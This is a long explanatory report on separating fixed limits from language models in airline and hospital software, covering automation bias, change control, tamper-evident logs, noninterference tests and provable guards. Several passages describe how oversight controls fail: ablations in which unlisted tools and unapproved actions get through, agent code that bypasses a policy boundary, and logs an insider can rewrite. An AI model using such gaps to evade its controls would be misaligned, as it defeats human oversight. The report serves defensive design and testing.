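Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures don't measure the effect of a real product. The review found no study that directly tested whether a language model's fluent prose makes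 the problem worse.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the measured bias may come from people who had little reason to check. Planners have a reason to check, but so do radiologists, and the mammogram results suggest that a reason isn't always enough.

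Advice can also influence people without misleading them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 simulation study with both safe and unsafe AI advice, doctors changed their prescribed dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some of those changes may have been improvements, so the figure doesn't show how often the advice caused errors.

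*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a more precise measure. People judge each case before seeing the software's output, and researchers count how often a correct judgement then becomes wrong. An airline could test its planners this way with invented cases, some with the wrong report time or the wrong day. The paper also cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

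Software that is nearly always right may get less scrutiny. The Melbourne pilots told investigators that they trusted the performance calculation, and the ATSB concluded that this trust made them less critical of the results. Planners might also become less critical of an evaluator with a good record. One remedy is to have the planner enter the report time herself before she sees the one the software used, so that she has to look it up.

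### Is the error only moved?

Most of these errors start outside the evaluator. One objection is therefore that a model unreliable enough to misapply a limit may also misread the facts, so separation would only move the error to an earlier step. Lu and colleagues, who built the clinical system MedDEx, accept part of this objection. They write that rule code can be only as reliable as the patient data it receives, and in their tests the code's agreement with clinicians fell sharply when the inputs were poorer.

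The reply is that the errors are narrower after the move and easier to cross-check. A model that applies a rule in prose can go wrong at any step of its reasoning. A model that fills in a form can only get a field wrong, and many fields have a second source. Suppose the model misreads the report time in 2% of requests and the crew system has it wrong in 1%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in

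0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or 2 cases in 10,000, and the comparison misses the error only if both give the same wrong time. In return, the two sources would disagree in about 3% of cases, and a person would have to settle each of those. If someone had typed the crew system's time from the same message that the model read, the errors would not be independent and the benefit could largely disappear.

There is fairly good evidence that the errors become narrower. When the model in the Greek grid assistant chose wrongly, it made errors such as picking a neighbouring hour or a similar dataset. An operator can check the hour against her question much more easily than she can retrace a calculation.

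The evidence on cross-checking is weaker. In Rajpurohit and colleagues' test with altered company figures, an independent source more than doubled the share of errors caught. At Melbourne, the people making the comparisons missed the error, although Airbus's simulation suggests that code would have caught it. None of this measures how often a comparison with records catches a fact that a language model has misread in a real request.

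Keeping the limit outside the model could also narrow the range of errors without reducing their number. Lu and colleagues scored how well complete treatment plans agreed with the clinician's, so their scores also reflect mistakes in reading the record. Separating the guideline from the model reduced total error on English lung cancer records with Qwen2.5-7B, where MedDEx scored 57.6 and the best method that left the guideline to the model scored 49.2. It made almost no difference on the Chinese records with Qwen3-8B, where MedDEx scored 53.9 and a plain prompt scored 53.4.

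Cross-checking is hardest when a fact has only one source. For instance, whether tonight's delay was unforeseen can't be determined from crew records. The airline could ask a second person to judge the delay before seeing the first person's answer, much as Emirates did with its two laptops, but both people would depend on the same account of what happened.

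## Who may change a limit, and what must be recorded?

Change control is the procedure by which people propose, review, approve, release and withdraw a value in the parameter store.

Reviewers have more to judge when an organization sets its own limit than when it adopts a regulator's. The FAA allows two pilots who report between 05:00 and 19:59 to fly for up to 9 hours. If the FAA changed that figure, an airline would only have to copy the new one correctly. If the airline wanted a stricter limit of its own, it would also have to justify the number.

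### One limit from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose pilots who report just after 05:00 often complain of fatigue, and their airline considers limiting them to 8 hours 30 minutes (510 minutes) of flying. The change would go through seven stages:

1. A planning manager proposes a maximum of 510 minutes for two-pilot crews who report between 05:00 and 05:59.
2. She attaches the evidence: the fatigue reports, and a list of last year's trips that the new limit would have rejected.
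3. A fatigue specialist who did not write the proposal checks the evidence and the exact entry that will go into the store.
4. The head of flight operations, who owns the limit, approves or rejects it.
5. The release software signs the entry and gives it a version number and an effective date, 1 December 2026.
6. The airline monitors fatigue reports, rejected plans and requests for exceptions.
7. If the limit doesn't help, the owner withdraws it by setting an end date.

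Withdrawing the limit should not delete its entry, because an auditor may need it later to explain why the software rejected a plan. The resolver also has to distinguish a withdrawn limit from one that someone forgot to load. After a withdrawal, only the FAA's 9-hour limit applies, but if the entry is missing, the resolver should send the case to a person.

The airline can make the FAA's limit stricter but not looser. A plan has to meet both limits, so the effective maximum is the lower of the two:

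min(540, 510) = 510 minutes

If someone typed 570 instead of 510, the effective maximum would be min(540, 570) = 540, which is still legal.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) applies the same principle to software that many customers share. KYA is an open-source product from Quadri's company, Veldt Labs, that scores how risky an AI agent is. Each customer may raise a default risk weight but not lower it. In one example, the default weight for personal data is 12 and a customer raises it to 30. The vendor can also send customers recommended changes. The software checks that each change has a valid signature, has not expired and doesn't loosen the default. A person at the customer then approves it, unless the customer has listed that setting for automatic approval. Someone who stole the vendor's signing key could make a customer's rules too strict but could not push them below the default. The vendor's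 administrators can still lower the default itself.

A change that tightens a limit needs review too, because a stricter value is not always safer. If a hospital sets a maximum dose too low, for example, it may leave patients undertreated.

### What a version number and a signature show

A version number identifies an entry but doesn't show that the entry is unchanged. Someone with access to the database could change 510 to 530 and leave "version 1" in place.

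A digital signature exposes that kind of edit. The release software computes the signature from the exact contents of the entry and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single character changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these contents, but not that 510 is a sensible limit, that the signer had the authority to set it, or that anyone read the evidence.

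An outdated entry also keeps its valid signature, so the signature check will pass if someone reloads last year's file. The store can prevent this by refusing any version lower than the one it holds. KYA puts an expiry date inside each signed update and checks it when saving the update, so nobody can hold back a signed update and apply it after it has expired.

### Cases open on the day of change

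On 20 November, a planner gets approval for a trip on 3 December with a 05:15 report time and 520 minutes of flying. Three days later, the airline releases the 510-minute limit, which takes effect on 1 December. The trip met the rules when the planner checked it but will exceed the limit on 3 December.

For a fatigue limit, the version in force on the day of the flight should apply, because the pilots' fatigue doesn't depend on when the planner made the check. For an offer that a customer has already accepted, the version in force on the day of the decision may be fairer. The limit's owner has to choose which date applies, and the store should record that choice with the limit. The airline can't choose for an FAA limit, because the law sets the transition.

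The software should recheck all affected plans as soon as the airline releases the new limit. The planner then has ten days to change the trip, instead of discovering the problem on the morning of the flight. The entry also has to state which event, such as reporting for duty or takeoff, determines whether the new limit applies. For a night-time limit, a crew might report at 23:50 on 30 November and take off after midnight.

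When a limit is corrected, the store must keep both the old and the new value, each with the date from which it applies and the date on which it entered the store. Suppose the release contained a typing error, 530 instead of 510, and someone noticed on 5 December. The correct value should have applied from 1 December, but the evaluator used 530 for four days. An auditor has to rerun those decisions with 530 to check whether the software worked properly, and with 510 to find the trips that exceeded the intended limit.

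### How ClinGuard controls changes

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed procedure for changing thresholds in a hospital. The framework, from a team at Duke University, is designed to coordinate tasks such as moving a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. A language model drafts the referral. A separate layer of code, the sentinel, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or sends it to a person.

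One of the sentinel's rules treats a patient as unstable if mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. The hospital sets both numbers. If the software has neither pressure readings nor data on drugs that raise blood pressure, it sends the case to the attending doctor.

ClinGuard divides its settings into invariants, which no hospital unit can switch off, and tunable values, which may vary within a declared range:

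| | Invariants | Tunable values |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | The checks run before every action that changes something; every claim has a source; unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval; the log records every verdict; every type of task has a named owner and a route to a person | Confidence cutoffs; deadlines; the risk level of a type of task; which staff review which exceptions; the length of monitoring periods |
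| Who approves a change | The institution's governance body | A safety and operations board |
| What the registry rejects | A specification that omits an invariant | A value outside its declared range |

The registry is the program that stores and releases these settings. Its range check catches only large errors. If the airline declared a range of 480 to 540 minutes for its new limit, the registry would reject 570 but accept 480 typed in place of 510. The range can restrain the person who adjusts the value only if someone else sets the range.

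A confidence cutoff is the minimum confidence required for a fact that the software extracts from a doctor's notes. The hospital first runs the software with a default cutoff of 0.9 in shadow mode, in which the software records its verdicts but takes no action. After a few hundred cases, clinicians who did not write the rules for the task judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cutoff. The owner of the task then weighs unnecessary alerts against missed problems, chooses a cutoff and records the reasons. If the hospital changes the model, the policies or the task, it has to calibrate the cutoff again.

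A few hundred cases are enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If clinicians checked 300 randomly chosen cases and found no missed problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3/300, at 95% confidence).

Before a new rule can block anything, it must pass tests on three kinds of case: those it must catch, legitimate ones it must let through, and those where it must reach no conclusion because information is missing. The hospital also reruns stored cases under the changed rule. Someone must review any case that the new rule blocks and the old one didn't. If the new rule allows a case that the old one blocked, a named person must approve the change. For each tunable value, the registry keeps the range, the sample the clinicians judged, the reasons for the choice, the approver and the date of the last calibration.

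Wu and colleagues demonstrated ClinGuard on past hospital records and synthetic patients, using one language model, but have not used it in live care. In the main load test, the sentinel approved none of the 674 transactions, partly because the records lacked required forms, so nobody has tested what happens after an approval. The team also planted faults, such as an invented policy identifier or outdated patient data. The right check caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic cases and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital records. But the team derived the types of fault from the checks, so these figures mainly show that the checks work as written.

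The tests provide even less evidence about change control. The confidence cutoffs are still the defaults, and no hospital has calibrated them on its own data. The team plans a trial at Duke Health. Three of the five authors are inventors on a pending patent application covering the system.

The procedure takes continuing work because every rule and threshold needs an owner, a review cycle and a decision about when to retire it. According to the paper, ClinGuard can record this work but cannot supply the staff to do it.

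### When a model drafts the rules

A model that cannot change a limit may still write the code that applies it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code that follows the guidelines in MedDEx, Lu and colleagues' clinical system. The models worked from published American and Chinese guidelines for lung cancer and from existing decision trees for the other two benchmarks. The team checked the code's structure, tried it on examples, compared it with the source documents and reviewed it, then froze it before the evaluation. They state that these checks are not independent clinical validation.

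The lung cancer rules show why a reviewer can't just compare the code with the guideline line by line. The code tries nine rules in order and uses the first that fits. The first rule sends patients to later-line treatment if their cancer has spread, has a mutation that drugs can target and has progressed despite earlier treatment. The second sends patients to first-line treatment if their cancer has spread and has such a mutation. If a model swapped these two rules, no patient would reach later-line treatment through them, although each line would still match the guideline.

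The last rule classifies every remaining patient without distant spread as "resectable", meaning that surgeons can remove the tumour. A reviewer should check how the code handles a patient whose record doesn't mention lymph nodes. If it assumes the nodes are free of cancer, the person who wrote that default has made a clinical decision.

A person who approves a model's draft of a rule owns the rule only if they have authority over it and understand the draft well enough to reject it. Lu and colleagues can take responsibility for translating a guideline into code, but they don't own the guideline. A hospital wanting to use the code would need its own clinical body to adopt it.

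A signature alone does not show that the reviewer checked the draft carefully. It is better evidence if she worked out the expected answers from the published rule before seeing the draft, and if the record shows what she corrected. A reviewer who approves fifty drafts without a correction may have received fifty good drafts, or she may not be reading them. The organisation can test this by planting errors in the drafts. If she finds six of ten, she probably misses a substantial share of similar real errors.

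Two people who review the same draft separately can also estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14, so about one error remains. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

Software may also propose changes to a limit after an incident. KYA does this for its risk weights but requires a person to approve each change. Its documentation warns that if changes were automatic, one false alarm could silently weaken the controls.

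### What a decision record needs

Replay means running a past decision again from its recorded inputs and versions to see whether the verdict is the same. An auditor needs these fields:

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Case facts, with their sources and times | They select the limit, and the evaluator compares them with it. |
| Every limit applied, with its version and effective date | The current value may differ from the one used. |
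| The exact build of the resolver and evaluator | Later code may treat the same inputs differently. |
| The verdict and its reasons | The auditor compares them with the result of the replay. |
| The model's version, the request and the model's output | They show how the model read the request. |
| Who approved or overrode the verdict, and when | No replay can recreate a person's decision. |

For the December trip, the record of the second check might look like this:

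```
decision:       0117 (recheck of 0093)
decided at:     23 November 2026, 15:12 UTC
case facts:     2 pilots (crew system)
                report 05:15, 3 December, Denver (crew system)
                520 minutes of flying (schedule, revision 3)
limits:         FAA Table A, 05:00-19:59, version 1: 540 minutes
                airline early start, version 1: 510 minutes,
                in force from 1 December 2026
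code:           resolver a41c, evaluator 9f2e
verdict:        rejected, 10 minutes over the airline limit
model:          not used for this recheck
person:         planner 88 notified 15:13, no override
previous hash:  7b1e...
signature:      c08d... (key 4)
```

The software should save the facts the language model extracts from each request, so an auditor can replay the verdict from them without running the model again. A second run might extract different facts from the same request.

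A record that only links to patient data may not preserve the values the software used. The example record in the ClinGuard paper identifies patient data by pointers, with a hash that can reveal any change. One pointer is a search for the patient's latest creatinine result, a measure of kidney function. An auditor who repeats the search a month later may get a newer result. The hash would show that the data had changed, but no one could recover the old value from it, so the hospital has to keep a copy of the data the software used.

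### What a hash chain can reveal

A decision record is useful as evidence only if nobody can quietly rewrite it. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, each record's code also depends on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the record numbered i and h(i) is its code. If someone changes 510 to 530 in record 117 to make the rejection look like a mistake, the record no longer matches its code. If they also recalculate that code, record 118 no longer matches its own code, which depends on the old code for record 117. ClinGuard verified a chain of 100,000 records in about two-thirds of a second.

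But someone who controls the log can recalculate every code from record 117 onwards, and the new chain will be consistent. They can also delete the last ten records, because the shorter chain is still valid. A secret key makes recalculating the codes harder only for people who don't hold it. Quadri writes that the operator of KYA cannot rewrite its records, but the paper also assumes a trusted operator who holds the key, and that operator could create a new chain that passes every check.

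Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain alone cannot stop a privileged insider from cutting it short or replacing it together with the software that checks it. The sentinel's side of the system signs each entry to show which component wrote it. Wu and colleagues also call for storage that nobody can overwrite, a read-only copy for the institution's overseers, and regular publication of the latest code to an outside witness. If the witness received the code for record 1,000 and the log now ends at 990, records have clearly been deleted. This doesn't protect records written since the last publication, so an airline that published once a day could lose up to a day's records without the witness's copy revealing it.

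KYA keeps a separate chain for each run of an agent, so many runs can write records at the same time. Deleting a whole chain breaks no link in the others, so to detect a deletion the operator also needs a protected list of the chains that should exist.

A hash chain also cannot reveal a decision that nobody recorded. ClinGuard therefore authorises nothing when it cannot write to its log, so the hospital needs another way to work when the log is down.

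### European and American rules

The EU AI Act regulates logging and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention hash chains or replay, so a compliant log could still lack what an auditor needs to repeat a verdict.

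Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or overriding the output. Overriding an output affects only that case, unlike changing a limit. It also doesn't permit anyone to break a legal limit, so a planner who may reject a plan that the software permits still cannot approve flying that the law forbids.

Neither article applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business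 federation.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions will not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. Such logs miss poor oversight and confusion about who is responsible, which cause many serious failures. This is a proposed reading of the law, not a regulator's ruling. Under it, the line about the planner in the example record would need more detail, such as what she saw and why she accepted the verdict.

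The US Food and Drug Administration uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A declared range for a tunable value is similar, because someone approves the permitted changes before anyone makes them.

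Wu and colleagues say that ClinGuard's fixed layer and versioned records help a hospital meet the requirements of such a plan. The records can show which version made a decision, but not whether the agency authorised that version. The plan covers the manufacturer's changes, while ClinGuard also lets the hospital adjust values. If a plan allowed a cutoff between 0.85 and 0.95, a hospital that chose 0.80 would be outside the plan, even if its own board approved the change.

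## How can the separation be tested and proved?

The guarantee an airline wants from its duty-time check is that, for a given set of limits and validated case facts, nothing the model writes can change the verdict. Let V be the verdict that the running system returns, P the parameter store, x the validated case facts and m everything the model writes. Then

V(P, x, m) = V(P, x, m′)

must hold for any two texts m and m′.

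The design D = E(R(P, x), x) has this property because the model's text doesn't appear in the formula. But the software may depart from the design, for example by letting the model's arguments overwrite the stored limit, so testers have to check the running software as well as the design.

### Noninterference

The separation is a form of noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*. According to SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can affect what is later visible to the second.

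The original concern was mainly secrecy. A user without security clearance should see the same outputs whatever a cleared user does, since any difference could reveal a secret. In the duty-time system, the aim is instead to protect the verdict from influence, so the model's text takes the place of the cleared user's actions, and the verdict takes the place of the outputs the uncleared user sees.

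To check noninterference, a tester has to run the same case at least twice, with different text from the model each time. From the log of a single run, the tester can confirm that no forbidden tool ran, but can't tell whether the verdict would have been different if the model had written something else.

Noninterference doesn't protect against wrong case facts. If the model gets the report time wrong, the verdict may change, but the property still holds because x has changed too. The property also doesn't ensure that anyone asks for a verdict. If the model outputs "the crew is legal" to the planner without calling the evaluator, no verdict has changed, so the airline also needs to test that nobody can publish a schedule without a verdict.

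### Changing a limit

One test is to change a limit in a copy of the store and see which verdicts change. Suppose the tester lowers the flight-time limit for two-pilot crews who report between 05:00 and 19:59 from 540 minutes to 510. The table shows the correct verdicts for six invented cases:

| Case | Pilots | Report time | Flying (minutes) | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
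| A | 2 | 06:00 | 510 | Permitted | Permitted |
| B | 2 | 06:00 | 511 | Permitted | Rejected |
| C | 2 | 06:00 | 540 | Permitted | Rejected |
| D | 2 | 06:00 | 541 | Rejected | Rejected |
| E | 2 | 04:30 | 500 | Rejected | Rejected |
| F | 3 | 06:00 | 530 | Permitted | Permitted |

Only B and C should change, because they have more than 510 minutes of flying but no more than 540. If they stay permitted, the evaluator is getting 540 from somewhere other than the store, such as a number written into the code, an old copy in memory or the model. If A changes, the code is wrongly rejecting plans that equal the limit.

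E and F show whether the change has affected the wrong cases. E falls under the 8-hour limit for early reports, so it would become "permitted" only if the new value also replaced that limit. F has a limit of 13 hours and would become "rejected" if the software applied the new value to three-pilot crews.

The tester can make the test harder by leaving the old table in the model's prompt and choosing a new limit that the model is unlikely to guess, such as 507 minutes. If the verdict changes between 507 and 508 minutes, the limit almost certainly came from the store.

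*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), from the same team as Policy-as-Skill, applies the same idea to whole sets of rules. It describes software that checks each action a company's AI agents want to carry out and allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Before new rules take effect, the company can rerun a fixed set of cases and list those that are newly allowed, denied or sent for review. The person approving the change then sees its effect on those cases as well as the edited text.

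VeriWeave can also show what would change a single decision. In one example, the software allows an action, but the decision becomes "review" if the supporting evidence is missing and "deny" if the action would send secret data outside the company. It finds these results by running the altered cases through the same decision rules, so they don't depend on a model's explanation of its reasons.

### Swapping the model

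If the verdict doesn't depend on the model's text, replacing the model shouldn't change the verdict. Mylonas and colleagues tested the Greek grid assistant with four models, and the four invariants held for all of them. The invariants also held when the team raised the main model's temperature to 0.3 and 0.7.

This is good evidence for those four rules, but it doesn't directly test whether equal facts produce equal verdicts. To test that, the tester should group the runs by their validated case facts. Any difference in verdict within a group is a violation. If two models extract different facts from the same request, at least one has misread it, and the tester should count that error separately.

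Swapping one language model for another tests only a small part of what a model could write, because most models produce fairly sensible text. A stricter test replaces the model with a script that sends an invented limit, a false claim of FAA approval, an impossible date or nothing at all. If the case facts come from the crew system, none of these should change the verdict.

### Removing the boundary

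A test with no failures may mean that the boundary works, or that the test cases never challenged it. To find out which, the tester can remove the boundary and run the cases again. In the duty-time system, this would mean letting the model supply the limit. If the model still got every case right, the test cases would be too easy to show what the boundary adds.

In addition to removing the whole governance layer, Mylonas and colleagues switched off its controls one at a time, each on the tasks that depended on it:

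| Control switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| Checks on the form of arguments | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
| List of permitted tools | All 9 attempts to use an unlisted tool got past the check |
| Operator approval | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
| Limit on steps | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps |

The other controls' protections stayed in place each time, so the team could trace each kind of failure to the missing control. The 9 unlisted tools didn't exist, so calls to them would have failed anyway. The team therefore added a harmless hidden tool that did exist. The software blocked it when the list was on and ran it when the list was off.

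Mohsenzadegan and colleagues similarly tested VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases, with and without individual controls. The complete system never allowed an action it should have denied or sent for review. It wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases without the evidence requirements, 21.2% without the rule that a denial overrides an approval, and 0.08% without the check for contradictory evidence. The correct answers follow the same rules VeriWeave enforces, so these percentages mainly show how many test cases depend on each control. The low figure for contradictions may mean that the check adds little or that few cases tested it.

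### Replaying old decisions

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish two ways to rerun an old case. Historical replay uses the rules that applied at the time, so it should give the same decision. Re-execution uses the current software and may give a different decision for a good reason. If an airline approved 520 minutes of flying under a limit of 540 and later lowered the limit to 510, historical replay should return "permitted" and re-execution should return "rejected".

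If historical replay gives a different verdict, the record is probably missing something the software used, such as the version of its time-zone database.

The airline can also use old records to test noninterference on real cases. The tester deletes the model's text from a record and replays the decision from the validated facts and the stored limits. If the verdict changes, or the software can't produce one, the original decision depended on the text. A matching verdict doesn't show that the decision was right.

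### What zero failures show

Suppose every run has the same probability p of breaking a rule, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is approximately 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of showing no failures.

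| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 1,416 | 0.21% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The grid assistant's 1,416 runs give an upper bound of 0.21% on the failure rate. At that rate, an organisation that made 1,000 checks a day would see about two failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 runs without a failure. At two seconds per request, one machine could finish them in a week, but someone would have to write enough different requests.

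The calculation should include only runs in which the rule could have failed. Only 180 of the 1,416 runs tested the approval rule, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.7%. In the main test of 590 runs, the model proposed an unlisted tool 15 times. The software blocked all 15 proposals, but the true rate at which such proposals get through could still be as high as 18%.

The runs were also not independent, because Mylonas and colleagues repeated the same 118 template-generated tasks. These tasks had only 87 distinct request texts, and all twelve multi-step tasks used the same two tools in the same order. At temperature zero, a model will usually give nearly the same answer when a request is repeated. Repetition can reveal random variation, but not errors that only a different request would trigger.

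If only the 87 distinct texts counted as independent runs, the upper bound would be 3.4%, about sixteen times higher. Even that bound holds only if the texts are a random sample of what operators ask, but the team chose them. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds describe the benchmark, not live operation.

### What can be proved

A tester can check every case for a small evaluator instead of a sample. A two-pilot crew can report at any of 1,440 minutes in the day, and a planned flight time of up to 24 hours gives another 1,440 possibilities. A program can try all 2,073,600 combinations quickly. If someone has independently worked out the expected answers from the published rule, a perfect result proves that the code applies Table A correctly over that whole range. It doesn't show that the model reads requests correctly.

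When there are too many cases to try, a developer may be able to prove a property from the decision rules. VeriWeave decides in this order:

1. If any rule that applies to the action forbids it, the decision is "deny".
2. Otherwise, if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing or no rule applies, the decision is "review".
3. Otherwise, the decision is "allow".

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues derive three properties. One is that adding permissive rules can't override a denial, because step 1 settles the decision before the software considers anything else. Another is that the order in which the software reads the rules doesn't affect the decision.

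A proof shows that replay is deterministic, meaning that the same request, rules, evidence checks and evaluation time always produce the same decision and reasons. The proof assumes that the record contains all these inputs, so replaying real decisions is still useful as a check.

The third property is that removing evidence can't turn "review" into "allow". This holds if the software judges each document separately. But VeriWeave also looks for contradictions between documents, and if a favourable document fails only because an unfavourable one contradicts it, removing the unfavourable one might lead to approval.

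These are short arguments about the decision rules, and a programmer could still implement the rules wrongly. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for authorising agents' actions that reduces this risk. Its core checks each call with functions that carry proofs written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Users still have to trust the compiler and the surrounding software. The boundary around the core also can't restrain arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run such code inside the same program might bypass it. The core cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy.

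A proof also can't show that the rules themselves are sensible. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled the cases independently and agreed on all of them. VeriWeave made no wrongful approvals, but it sent 30 cases to review that both people would have allowed, so it matched their labels in 80% of cases. Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, matched them in 97.3% and also made no wrongful approvals. Only 70 of the cases called for denial or review, so the upper bound on the wrongful approval rate is about 4% for both systems. The test is too small to show which system is safer, but rules with provable properties can clearly create a lot of unnecessary review.

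### Checking the tests with a solver

Tests can be wrong too, especially when a language model writes them. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for mistakes with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none.

MANTRA creates tests for agents that have to follow a written manual. One example is a company manual on buying hardware, under which an employee must check the stockroom before ordering a monitor. GPT-5.4 writes two things from the manual:

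- Checks on the agent's actions in a particular case, such as "the agent must not create a purchase order if the monitor is in stock".
- A model of the procedure, which describes what each tool requires before it can run and what it changes.

The solver, Z3, then searches for a sequence of up to 16 actions that passes all the checks but breaks the procedure. If it finds one, the checks may be too weak or the procedure too strict. It also searches for a sequence that follows the procedure but fails exactly one check. If it finds one, the failed check may be too strict. A language model selects what to correct, ordinary code makes the correction, and the solver runs again.

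MANTRA generated 703 tests across six subject areas, and 297 passed this process automatically. Anand and colleagues read those 297 tests and removed 12 because of problems such as requiring an exact wording. They found no case in which GPT-5.4 had made the same mistake in both the checks and the procedure. But the solver would not catch such a mistake, because GPT-5.4 produces both from the same text. They state that MANTRA does not formally certify compliance with the manual, and it can miss conflicts that take more than 16 actions to appear.

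An airline could use a solver to compare its evaluator with a second version of the rule, written by someone else. If one version put a 05:00 report in the 8-hour row and the other put it in the 9-hour row, the solver could return 05:00 with 520 minutes of flying as a case where they disagree. Trying every combination is simpler for Table A alone, but a solver is more useful when many limits interact, such as the flight-time limits and the 100-hour limit over 28 days.

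### Policies that no guard can enforce exactly

In their November 2026 preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that some policies on a language model's output are impossible to enforce perfectly. In their proof, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that either blocks or passes each text. An exact guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one.

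A policy is decidable if some program can always determine, in a finite number of steps, whether a text is forbidden. If the language model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. This is because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard, and an exact guard can be used to decide the policy.

A policy is undecidable if no program can correctly sort every text into permitted and forbidden. One example is a policy that forbids any computer program that would ever carry out a harmful action. A ban on a fixed list of phrases, by contrast, is decidable. Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and obtain an exact guard. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

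Amer and colleagues note that an exact guard exists in principle for a model with a maximum output length, because such a model can't produce every text, although no general method can construct the guard for every length. They also note that the theorem covers possible mistakes regardless of how often they happen, so a guard for an undecidable policy may still work well in ordinary use.

Checking a typed value against a limit is decidable, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. An exact evaluator can enforce the policy "reject the plan if its flight time exceeds the limit" by comparing two whole numbers, such as 520 and 480. This holds even if the model can write any text, because the validating code rejects whatever doesn't fit the required form. The same reasoning applies to decimals with a fixed number of digits and to a finite table of limits.

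Some questions about all possible plans are also decidable. Amer and colleagues note that an algorithm can determine whether any arithmetic statement that uses addition but not multiplication is true. One such question is whether any plan could pass the evaluator and still exceed 100 hours in 28 days, because it involves only sums and comparisons. A solver can in principle always answer it, though a large problem may take too long.

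Controlling actions can also be easier than judging text. No program can always determine whether code written by a model will eventually publish an illegal crew schedule. But software that intercepts every attempt to publish only has to check whether the schedule has a "permitted" verdict. Amer and colleagues prove that exact control is possible when someone has specified the forbidden actions and the software can observe and stop every one.

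An airline that wanted a guard to block "any explanation that would mislead a planner" would first have to define which explanations count as misleading. Amer and colleagues prove a related policy undecidable, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They say the proof does not apply to persuading real people.

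## How is the separation applied in aviation?

Aircraft software kept limits separate from the code that applies them long before language models existed. In 2011, the US standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software. The standard calls such data a parameter data item, which it defines as a set of data that changes how a program behaves without changing the program itself, and that the developer manages separately, with its own version.

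Suppose an aircraft warns its pilots when they fly too fast for the current flap setting. The program compares the airspeed with a table that gives a maximum speed for each setting, and the table is the parameter data item. If the manufacturer builds a variant with stronger flaps, it can raise the speeds in the table without changing the program.

The developer may verify the table separately only under certain conditions:

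- Tests show that the program works correctly with every table that has the permitted structure and range of values, not just the current one.
- The program also copes safely with a table that breaks those rules.
- Testers can check all the behaviour that the contents of the table produce.
- The project's records allow the developer to manage the table separately.

Otherwise, the developer has to test the program and the table together. Checking the table means confirming that every value is correct and consistent with the others, with the same rigour the program requires.

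The condition about other tables is useful for any parameter store, because an airline that tests its evaluator only with today's limits knows little about how the evaluator will behave when those limits change.

### The data chain

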